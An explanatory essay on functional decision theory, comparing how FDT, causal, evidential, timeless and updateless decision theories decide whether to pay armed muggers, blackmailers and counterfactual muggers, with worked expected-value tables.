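# Functional decision theory on whether to pay or refuse a mugger

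## The mugger's demand and the theories that judge it

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational person should choose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to two older theories, neither of which is generally accepted. According to FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision-making process, and you should count every place where that output matters, including the minds of people who predict you. This seems to imply, surprisingly, that if robbers can foresee who will hand over money, it may be better to be someone who won't.

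The main case is an ordinary armed robbery. A mugger stops you in the street, points a gun at you and threatens to shoot unless you hand over your wallet. You make one decision, with no time to prepare.

Most people would hand over the wallet, and simple arithmetic supports them. Let *w* be the value of what the mugger demands, *L* your loss if he carries out the threat, and *s* the chance that he carries it out if you refuse. You lose *w* if you pay and *s* × *L* on average if you refuse. Suppose the wallet is worth $100 to you and getting shot is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the mugger shoots one refuser in ten, refusing has an expected loss of $100,000. Refusing would have a lower expected loss than paying only if he shot fewer than one refuser in ten thousand.

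Before you met the mugger, being a payer or a refuser could already affect your chance of meeting one. Muggers want money, so a mugger who could tell payers from refusers would leave the refusers alone. Let *t_pay* be the chance that a payer meets a mugger in a given year and *t_refuse* the same chance for a refuser. On average, a payer then loses *t_pay* × *w* a year and a refuser loses *t_refuse* × *s* × *L*. If one payer in a hundred meets a mugger each year and no refuser ever does, payers lose an average of $1 a year and refusers lose nothing. But if even one refuser in ten thousand meets a mugger each year, with the other figures unchanged, refusers lose an average of $10 a year, ten times as much as payers.

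If you work out in the morning whether to pay a mugger, you include all the days on which no one pulls a gun on you. In the street, you take the gun as given. Theories of rational choice differ on which calculation you should follow once the mugger is there.

### Five theories of choice

The theories share a starting point, which is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much you value an outcome. An act's expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it, is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

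EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

A rational agent picks the act with the highest total. Most of the disagreement is about the word "if".

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), "if" means "given the news that", so you work out how likely each outcome is assuming you have learned that you acted a certain way. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory a mathematical foundation in 1965. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) puts the rule in plain English as taking the action you would be glad to hear you had taken.

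Causal decision theory (CDT) grew out of the concern that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Robert Stalnaker suggested the solution in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a version in 1978, and Lewis published his own in 1981. A causal decision theorist considers only what her act would cause. She imagines changing the act, traces the effects of that change, and holds everything else fixed.

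Yudkowsky presented timeless decision theory (TDT) in his 2010 paper. He treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, much as 12 is the output of 7 + 5. The agent decides as if she were determining that output. If another person or a machine runs the same computation, her choice determines its output there too.

Dai (2009) had published updateless decision theory (UDT) a year earlier, in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. Dai describes an agent that knows its own program and has received an input consisting of all its memories and sensory data. The agent considers what would logically follow if the program returned one answer to that input instead of another. The theory is called updateless because the agent does not first discard the possible worlds that its observations have ruled out. In effect, the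 agent does what it would have committed itself to before observing anything.

FDT was an attempt to state the idea that TDT and UDT share. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a decision function, the rule that turns an agent's beliefs, goals and observations into a choice. Two things are "subjunctively dependent" when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not either causes the other. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither sends the other a signal, yet if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would tell you nothing about the other. Agents are linked when their choices depend on the same decision function, as the calculators' results depend on the same sum. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision function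 that gives the best outcome. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines a change in whatever subjunctively depends on it.

Levinstein and Soares later defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). The theory still lacks a general method for determining what subjunctively depends on what, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps its largest open problem. This matters for muggings because applying the theory requires judging whether a mugger's expectations depend on your decision function at all.

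### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for separating these theories, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already studied you. Before leaving, she put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

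| | She expected you to take only B | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent judges each act by the outcomes she would expect if she learned she had done it. Given that she takes only B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only B.

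A CDT agent takes both boxes. She reasons that the money is already in place and that her choice can't change the probability that box B is full, so taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking box B alone. The predictor can follow this reasoning and leaves box B empty, so the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

An FDT agent takes one box and reaches the same figures as the EDT agent by different reasoning. The predictor has in effect worked out what her decision function will return, so the prediction and the act are like the two calculators. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and that the box is probably empty. She does not believe that her choice sends anything back in time. TDT and UDT agents also take one box.

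EDT and FDT recommend different actions when a correlation does not come from a prediction. Suppose that a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since the lesion does not depend on what anyone decides. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused and keep it only for its historical importance, but the same contrast applies to muggers. A mugger who chooses victims by guessing how they will respond resembles Newcomb's predictor, while one who robs whoever comes down the alley is closer to the lesion, at least in how he chooses victims.

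Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT and argues that taking both is right against any predictor we could build with present technology. Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which would have to simulate your thoughts. You could not then tell whether you were the person or the simulation, so you should take one box even by CDT's standards.

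The usual reply to the argument that one-boxers end up richer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what you are going to do, not to how you decide, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Similarly, a mugger interested only in wallets would have no reason to care which theory of rationality makes a person refuse.

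### Judging an act and judging a policy

An act is what you do on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make, such as "refuse whenever threatened". According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents choose the best act, judged by their current beliefs, whereas a UDT agent chooses the best policy, judged by the beliefs she held before observing anything.

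The same page gives an example in which the victim makes the threat. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat at that point would only add to Alice's losses, so under CDT she should let it go. But a policy of carrying out such threats may be worth having if thieves seldom steal from people who follow through. A victim who refuses a mugger is in Alice's position. Refusing does her no good once the gun is out, and any benefit comes from robberies that this mugger or others never attempted.

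FDT's position on this is less clear than UDT's. The equations in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper select an action for the observation the agent has made, though the two say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she selects among policies. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the paper as neutral between TDT, in which the agent updates on what she sees before comparing her options, and UDT, in which she does not. The difference is large for a mugging, because a victim who updates on the gun in TDT's way does not count the muggings that her policy prevented, which provide most of the case for refusing.

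The dispute is partly about what counts as doing well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often call one theory better than another without defining good performance. Refusers might do better over a lifetime, but payers do better from the moment the gun appears. Schwarz (2018), in the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, identifies the lifetime measure as FDT's main idea, that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have it. Causal decision theorists can grant that the pattern is good and still reject the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is itself irrational. By the same reasoning, it might be rational to make yourself a refuser even though each refusal is a mistake.

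The practical way to bridge that gap is to precommit, which means binding yourself in advance to an action you may later wish to avoid. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, suggests a contract with a third party. If you expect to be reluctant to hand over $100 when the time comes, you agree now to forfeit $1,000 unless you do. Given the chance before Newcomb's predictor examined her, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, because doing so at that stage would cause the predictor to fill it. An FDT agent doesn't need the contract if the predictor is accurate, because she already acts as she would have wished to bind herself to act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and adds that it works better the more predictive power the other side has.

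### Four things called mugging

Writers on decision theory use the word "mugging" for several different problems. Here, "mugging" without a qualifier means the armed robbery described above, in which the victim risks her life to keep a wallet. In blackmail, a closely related problem, someone threatens a harm such as exposure or financial ruin unless the victim pays. In the cleanest versions, such as the "mechanical blackmail" that critics and defenders of FDT discuss, the blackmailer can predict the answer before making the threat. Counterfactual mugging, which Nesov invented, involves no threat. A perfectly honest predictor asks you for $100 because a fair coin landed tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, provided you were the sort of person who pays on tails. In Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger promises or threatens something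 so vast that even a minute chance of its being real seems to justify paying.

In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The victim puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, calculates an expected gain of nearly 100 days, and hands the wallet over. Nobody in this story gains or loses from having a reputation for refusing, which is the main reason to consider refusing in the armed robbery.

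"Never give in to muggers" is a poor summary of FDT, because judging by policies seems to favour refusing the armed robber but favours paying in the counterfactual case. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an agent who judges by policies pays the stranger even though she can no longer gain anything by doing so.

Two questions about the armed mugging remain open. The first is whether FDT does recommend refusal, given what actual muggers know about their victims and how they choose them. The second concerns martyrdom, which here means refusing for the sake of a policy even though you expect the mugger to kill you. A policy of refusing can be excellent on average for a thousand potential victims and still kill the one who has to carry it out, and it is not obvious that a theory built to serve an agent's own goals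 can recommend that she follow it.

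## How functional decision theory decides whether to pay

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a threat in a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours will stop it. The program notifies the victim by letter as soon as it starts. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but fears exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The question is whether a victim who gets the letter should pay.

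A mugger can lose his nerve when his victim refuses, but the program makes publication automatic after a refusal. In the symbols used for the street mugging, *w* is $1,000, *L* is $1,000,000 and *s* is 1.

The blackmailer's risk matters just as much, because it gives her a reason to leave refusers alone. If she starts the program, she gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she should start it only if she is more than 99.9% sure of getting her money. A blackmailer with nothing to lose could write to everyone, and then refusing would not prevent the blackmail. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, describes a ransomware attack with the same incentive. If the company refuses, the extortionist suffers wasted effort, bad publicity and trouble with the police, and so attacks only companies that seem likely to pay.

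### What each agent imagines on reading the letter

EDT, CDT and FDT agents all compare the expected value of paying with the expected value of refusing. They differ in what they hold fixed while they compare. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, they calculate:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = letter)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = letter)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(letter) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, *a* is the act the agent is considering (pay or refuse), and OBS is what the agent has observed. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting something to a chosen value and then recalculating only what depends on it.

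An EDT agent takes the letter as given and considers what each act would be evidence of. Paying would be evidence that she will lose $1,000, and refusing would be evidence that she will lose $1,000,000, so she pays. (Strictly, this requires a blackmailer who sometimes errs. If a refuser could never get the letter, the agent could not work out probabilities conditional on receiving it and refusing.) A CDT agent also takes the letter as given. She imagines her act changing while the program keeps running, arrives at the same two figures and pays. Both agents got the letter because the blackmailer can predict that they will pay. Either would gladly have paid something beforehand to bind herself to refuse.

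In FDT's formula, the letter is an input to the agent's decision function and need not exist in every world she imagines. She considers what would happen if the function returned "pay" or "refuse" when given such a letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same function, so when she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees this, the letter arrives and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program.

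| | If she pays | If she refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT agent | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 | Pay |
| CDT agent | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 | Pay |
| FDT agent | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter arrives, she loses nothing | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the FDT agent does respond to the evidence in her hand, though she may seem to ignore it. With no letter, she would be choosing her function's output for a different input. She refuses because she doesn't discard the worlds in which no letter came, as most people would without thinking. If she discarded them before choosing, she would be left with the CDT agent's two figures and would pay.

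### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent never gets the letter, so she never has to act on her policy of refusing. Refusing costs her money only if the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Yudkowsky and Soares first set the chance of that mistake at 0.09%. A refuser then gets the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $1,000,000 when she does, for an average loss of $900. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses.

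The FDT agent refuses even after getting the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000. In total, 100,000 payers would lose $100 million, while 100,000 refusers would lose $90 million, all of it borne by 90 people. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, none of those 90 would wish to switch to CDT, even while holding the letter, because each imagines that if she switched she would be a tempting target and get more letters.

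If the blackmailer makes mistakes more often, the FDT agent pays. The paper gives the higher error rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because that is lower than 0.09% and would make refusing even better, with an average loss of only $110. The argument works at a rate of about 0.11%, where a refuser loses $1,100 on average and a payer still loses $1,000. The two policies break even at 0.1%, or one mistake per thousand refusers.

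This is a demanding standard. Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, and an FDT agent takes one box. With the usual prizes, the agent would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%. But if a blackmailer misjudged 1% of refusers, refusers would lose $10,000 each on average, ten times as much as payers, so an FDT agent would pay. The required accuracy differs because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a good chance of $1,000,000, while a refuser risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

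### A rule for refusing

The same comparison works for any demand. On average a payer loses *t_pay* × *w* and a refuser loses *t_refuse* × *s* × *L*, so an FDT agent refuses only if

*t_refuse* × *s* × *L* < *t_pay* × *w*

or, after dividing both sides by *t_pay* × *s* × *L*,

*t_refuse* / *t_pay* < *w* / (*s* × *L*)

The left side is a refuser's risk of being mugged divided by a payer's. If refusers meet one mugger for every ten that payers meet, it is 1/10. The right side is the mugger's demand divided by the average loss from refusing him. In mechanical blackmail, a payer is certain to get the letter and the program is certain to publish if it isn't paid, so the left side is the blackmailer's error rate and the right side is 1/1,000.

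The rule doesn't depend on how common muggings are. If they became ten times as frequent for payers and refusers alike, the ratio on the left would stay the same. An FDT agent has more at stake in choosing the right policy in a dangerous city than in a quiet village, but danger alone gives her no extra reason to refuse.

If refusing has no effect on who gets mugged, the left side is 1, and the agent should refuse only if *s* × *L* is less than *w*. A CDT agent facing the mugger makes the same calculation. On a simple demand like this one, FDT and CDT can recommend different things only if the victim's policy changes her chance of facing the demand.

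*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds this fallback into a modified version of FDT. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that seem to match her own decision-making, such as a simulation of her in a predictor's computer. She weights each possible match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if acting on the match raises her expected utility. The paper predicts that she will often find no match she can use. Doubt about a match affects her decision in the same way as a predictor's error rate. Suppose you are 99% sure that the blackmailer can foresee your refusal, but think there is a 1% chance that she writes to you regardless. Refusing would cost you $10,000 on average, so you should pay.

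The size of the demand can matter more than the blackmailer's skill. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version of mechanical blackmail in which the victim is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system's behaviour threatens it with a computer virus that will crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. With a loss of exactly $150 million, the right side of the rule is two-thirds. Even if the researcher misjudged six refusers in ten, refusing would cost an average of $90 million, which is less than the $100 million demanded.

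Schwarz considers a much smaller demand in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who will spare you from ruin for one dollar. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz describes the blackmailer as extremely reliable but gives no figure. If the blackmailer misjudged one refuser in 100,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, and an FDT agent would agree with Schwarz that you should pay.

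### The rule in the street

In an invented example of an armed robbery, the mugger wants a wallet worth $100 to you, and getting shot would be as bad as losing $10 million. The more often muggers shoot people who refuse, the more protection refusing must offer to be worthwhile.

| Share of refusers whom muggers shoot | Average cost of refusing one mugger | Refuse only if refusers meet fewer than |
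|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000,000 | 1 mugger for every 100,000 that payers meet |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1 for every 1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 1 for every 100 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 1 for every 10 |
| 0.001% | $100 | 1 for every 1 |

If muggers shoot everyone who refuses, a policy of refusing has to prevent all but 1 in 100,000 of the muggings that a payer would suffer. If they shoot 1% of refusers, it has to prevent all but 1 in 1,000. In the bottom row, the expected loss from refusing equals the value of the wallet, so a CDT agent would be indifferent too.

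These requirements are severe, because refusing works only if strangers can recognise a refuser. Suppose muggers could identify refusers 99 times in 100 and always let them pass. Refusers would then be mugged a hundredth as often as payers. If muggers shot 1% of those who refused, a refuser would still lose an average of $1,000 for every $100 a payer lost. For refusal to break even, muggers could fail to recognise a refuser only once in 1,000 times.

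A larger demand makes refusing easier to justify. If the mugger wanted $10,000 and muggers still shot 1% of refusers, refusing would have to prevent only nine muggings in ten. The smaller the demand, the larger the share of muggings that refusing must prevent, so FDT does not support refusing on principle however little the mugger wants.

The rule also assumes that muggers don't harm people who pay. If muggers shoot one payer in 10,000, each mugging costs a payer $1,100 on average, with $1,000 coming from the risk of being shot and $100 from the wallet. Even this slight danger therefore adds far more to the case for refusing than the loss of the wallet does. If muggers shoot 1% of refusers, a policy of refusing now has to prevent all but about 1 mugging in 91, a much weaker requirement than all but 1 in 1,000.

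So FDT has no general rule against paying. With the original figures, an FDT agent pays unless muggers can tell refusers from payers almost without error.

### XOR blackmail and refusal without deterrence

FDT agents can also refuse for reasons other than discouraging threats. If you know that the mugger's gun is a toy, *s* is zero and refusing does you no harm, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents all keep their wallets. In XOR blackmail, named after the logical term "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true, an EDT agent pays while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

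In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty then sends you a letter asking for $1,000. Before sending it, she found out whether the rumour was true and predicted whether you would pay if you received the letter. She explains in the letter that she sends it only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. For simplicity, her predictions are always correct.

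| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| You are someone who would pay | No letter, you lose $1,000,000 | Letter, you lose $1,000 |
| You are someone who would refuse | Letter, you lose $1,000,000 | No letter, you lose nothing |

Once the letter has come, only two of the four outcomes are possible, and the EDT agent compares them. If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites and will lose only $1,000, but if she refuses, she can be sure that she has termites. Paying is much better news, so she pays. The predictor can therefore collect $1,000 from any EDT agent whose house is sound.

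A CDT agent reasons that the house either has termites or doesn't, and that paying would cost her $1,000 more either way. An FDT agent compares the two rows of the table. Her decision function affects in which cases the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. If the house is infested, payers and refusers both lose $1,000,000. If it isn't, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing.

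Levinstein and Soares present the FDT agent's reasoning slightly differently. In their account, she assumes that paying when her house has termites would cost her $1,001,000 in total. But an agent who pays would never have received the letter if her house had termites, so she would have lost only the $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy with either figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast CDT and FDT by asking each agent, after she has refused and found termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which means she imagines an infallible predictor making a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the letter would never have come. Holding the letter fixed doesn't hurt the CDT agent here, because the letter doesn't affect whether she has termites, but it leads her to pay in mechanical blackmail.

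Soares and Fallenstein's original version shows how much an EDT agent can lose. A trading system has invested in a company and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal there that would cost the system $150 million. A researcher makes the same kind of either-or offer and asks for $100 million. A system that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million, from the possible scandal. A system that would pay has the same expected loss from the scandal and also pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

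As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail even if she has perfect self-knowledge. Only complete certainty that she won't pay would stop her, because then she couldn't consider paying at all. EDT's defenders therefore can't rely on their answer to the smoking lesion, which is that an agent who knows her own desires already has whatever evidence the lesion would give her, so smoking tells her nothing more.

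Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the case supports David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT agents "manage the news", but they prefer an example without an unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, John. In each of two rounds he sees a light, red for torture and green for release, that is right 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. An EDT agent in John's place pays. If he is the sort of person who pays, the red light in front of him may be one he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence of torture. The coin has landed the same way whether or not he pays, so CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed question about what John should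 believe when he doesn't know which round he is in.

Whether XOR blackmail counts as blackmail is debatable. Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *Termite dilemma*, objects to the name because the case isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to add any. The letter even helps someone known to refuse, since it comes only when she has termites and so warns her for free.

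A known refuser avoids the letters that payers with sound houses receive, which resembles deterrence. But refusing would be right even without that benefit, because paying does nothing about the termites. Mugging victims can use this argument only if refusing would not put them in more danger. When the gun is loaded and the mugger is willing to fire, refusing does put them in more danger, so an FDT agent refuses only if her policy prevents enough muggings to make up for it.

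## Why muggings that did not happen can count

A policy of refusing to pay helps you when a mugger judges that you would refuse and leaves you alone. Once someone points a gun at you, you know that this hasn't happened. CDT and EDT agents then ignore the cases where the mugger would have left them alone, but an FDT agent still counts those cases when deciding whether to pay.

An FDT agent who sees the gun learns which choice she faces but does not rule out other worlds, just as with the blackmailer's letter. Her decision function works like a table that lists what she would do for each thing she might observe, and she is now filling in the entry for "armed mugger". She compares how well things would go with "pay" and with "refuse" in that entry, across all the worlds she thought possible beforehand. A mugger who can predict her has in effect read the entry before deciding whether to approach,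 so it also makes a difference in worlds where he stays away.

Counting worlds you know you are not in usually leads to the same choices as ordinary reasoning. Suppose you see rain and wonder whether to take an umbrella. Nothing that happens on a dry day depends on what you would do in the rain, so dry days add the same amount to the value of both options and you can ignore them. Worlds without a gun cancel out in the same way, unless something in them depends on what you would do at gunpoint.

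In an invented example, a mugger watches people walk past an alley. He robs everyone he expects to pay and no one else, but he mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. As before, the wallet is worth $100, and he shoots 1% of those who refuse him, so refusing costs $100,000 on average.

| | If you pay | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss each time you walk past the alley | $100 | $10 |
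| Average loss once he has pulled the gun | $100 | $100,000 |

An FDT agent refuses because it compares the figures for walking past the alley, while CDT and EDT agents pay because they compare the figures for facing the gun. Refusing has the better figures only when the comparison includes the 9,999 in 10,000 refusers whom the mugger never approaches.

### Paying when the coin lands tails

Nesov's counterfactual mugging tests whether outcomes that did not happen can count, without involving a threat. A predictor asks you for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails.

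| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are someone who would pay | You gain $10,000 | You lose $100 | You gain $4,950 |
| You are someone who would refuse | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

When the predictor asks for the money, you know that the coin landed tails. Paying now loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse.

FDT and UDT agents pay. In FDT's formula, the news that the coin landed tails is an input to the agent's decision function. To decide whether to hand over $10,000 on heads, the predictor has to work out what that function returns for the same input. If it returns "pay", the agent gains money on average. She would still hand over her $100 if the predictor offered only $101 on heads, because the policy of paying would be worth 50 cents on average.

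An agent who pays on tails and a victim who refuses at gunpoint both accept a loss because their policies do well in cases they now know did not happen. An FDT agent can therefore consistently pay Nesov's predictor and refuse an armed robber.

Paying the mugger on tails is harder to defend than refusing to pay in mechanical blackmail. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a victim who is inclined to refuse can reason that a refuser would never have received the letter. But the mugger's coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is, and an agent who pays on tails knows that she will get nothing back for her $100.

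### Why a TDT agent keeps the $100

TDT agents also treat a choice as the output of a computation that a predictor may share. In Yudkowsky's terms, multiplication is an algorithm, because its output varies with its inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation, because its inputs are fixed and it can have only one output. By analogy, a TDT agent who has seen tails is choosing the output of her algorithm with tails as an input. The predictor ran the same computation, so the agent is linked to the predictor just as an FDT agent would be.

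A TDT agent updates on the coin landing tails before she compares her options, so she gives the heads world a probability of zero. Her computation is still linked to the predictor, but that link could have earned her the $10,000 only in the heads world, so it adds nothing to the value of paying. She compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

This refusal counts against TDT by standards Yudkowsky proposes. He calls a decision algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A TDT agent who hears about the predictor's offer before the toss would wish for an algorithm that pays on tails, since that would be worth $4,950 to her. Yudkowsky also considers it a terrible sign for a theory if its followers would pay to avoid learning the truth. If the predictor asked for an answer before revealing how the coin had landed, a TDT agent would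 agree to pay on tails. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $4,950 to keep the result hidden until she has answered.

Yudkowsky's main argument for TDT does not cover this case. It concerns what he calls decision-determined problems, in which your outcome depends on what you choose but not on how you reach the choice. He imagines an agent named Gloria who works out which choice leads to the best outcome and makes it. No one can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems, and Yudkowsky designed TDT to match her. However, his definition of these problems includes only choices that the agent definitely faces at some point. If Nesov's coin lands heads, the predictor rewards the agent for a choice she never faces. A mugger who leaves a refuser alone is also responding to a choice she never has to make, so the argument does not cover deterring ordinary muggers either.

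### What a TDT agent does at gunpoint

Yudkowsky does not apply TDT to armed robbery, so what it recommends there has to be inferred from his rule. His closest example is a superintelligence that threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. He says an AI able to rewrite its own code could save her by changing how it decides. He would think poorly of any decision algorithm that didn't make this change if the threat were to wipe out its entire species. So he has no general objection to giving in to threats. But nothing in the example suggests that the superintelligence avoids threatening people who would refuse, which is the usual reason for refusing a mugger.

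Suppose a TDT agent treats the gun as a settled fact, as she treats the coin landing tails. She can then no longer count keeping this mugger away as a benefit of a policy of refusing. With the figures from the alley, refusing costs her $99,900 more on average than paying, so she needs some other benefit at least that large to justify refusing.

One possible benefit of refusing is that future muggers who can predict her will leave her alone. If she always pays and has a one in a hundred chance of meeting a mugger each year, she can expect to lose about $50 over the next 50 years. Even if refusing now kept every future mugger away, it would save her only that $50.

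The other possible benefit comes from victims elsewhere whose choices depend on the same computation, even if they aren't exact copies of her on an identical street. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who simulates someone in many rooms with different coloured walls. The colour doesn't affect the decision, so Yudkowsky expects nearly all the simulated people to choose as the real one does. A victim on another street could be linked to her for the same reason. But the money other victims save matters to her only if she cares about them, so a selfish TDT agent who treats the gun's presence as settled will pay.

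On another reading of TDT, an agent refuses a mugger who predicts perfectly and approaches only people he predicts will pay. Yudkowsky bases the theory on Pearl's method of changing one variable and recalculating only what depends on it. The mugger's approach depends on his victim's computation, so when a TDT agent imagines refusing, she also has to recalculate whether he approaches. She concludes that he would have stayed away, even though she can see his gun. She would still keep her $100 in counterfactual mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on her computation.

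Yudkowsky's view of another case fits this second reading. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gibbard and Harper proposed, you see what is in box B before deciding whether to take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky argues that any reflectively consistent theory would have you leave the $1,000, even when you can see the million in box B. But he states TDT's decision procedure only informally, and his statement doesn't settle how an agent should treat a gun she has already seen. If she treats the gun as a fixed fact, only her links to future predictors and other victims can justify refusing. The mugger's own prediction can also justify refusing if she recalculates whether he would have come.

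### Whether you should pay for a world that isn't real

The usual argument for paying Nesov's predictor is that, before the toss, you would gladly have signed a contract forcing you to pay on tails. If you judge ways of making decisions by the results you expect beforehand, you will prefer one that pays. It would be odd to approve of paying on tails and then change your mind when tails comes up, because you had already allowed for that result.

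Yudkowsky says the best intuitive case he has heard for this kind of reasoning is a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and a stranger will drive you home only if he expects you to reward him once you get there. You can't lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and he wants $100 for it. Paying gains you nothing once you are home, but if you are someone who wouldn't pay then, the driver can tell and leaves you in the desert. He only wants his $100 and isn't rewarding irrationality.

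Critics reply that in counterfactual mugging you made no such commitment. The predictor tossed the coin before you had heard of the offer, so it is unclear why you should act as if you had agreed to pay. In Newcomb's problem, they add, someone who acts as if she had committed to taking one box almost always finds it full. But in counterfactual mugging, someone who sees tails keeps her $100 by acting as if she had made no commitment. If rational agents are supposed to win, keeping the money looks like winning. Parfit's hitchhiker at least got a ride home for his $100, while an agent who pays on tails never receives anything.

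Higher stakes strengthen the objection. Suppose that on tails the predictor asks to cut off your hand, and that on heads he would have saved your life if you were someone who would agree. Many people who would give up $100 to follow a policy might not give up a hand. One answer is to imagine a friend who would risk serious injury to save your life because she trusts you to do the same for her. If she is the one who needs help, it seems wrong to back out just because you never needed hers. But your sacrifice would save a real friend, whereas losing your hand on tails saves no one.

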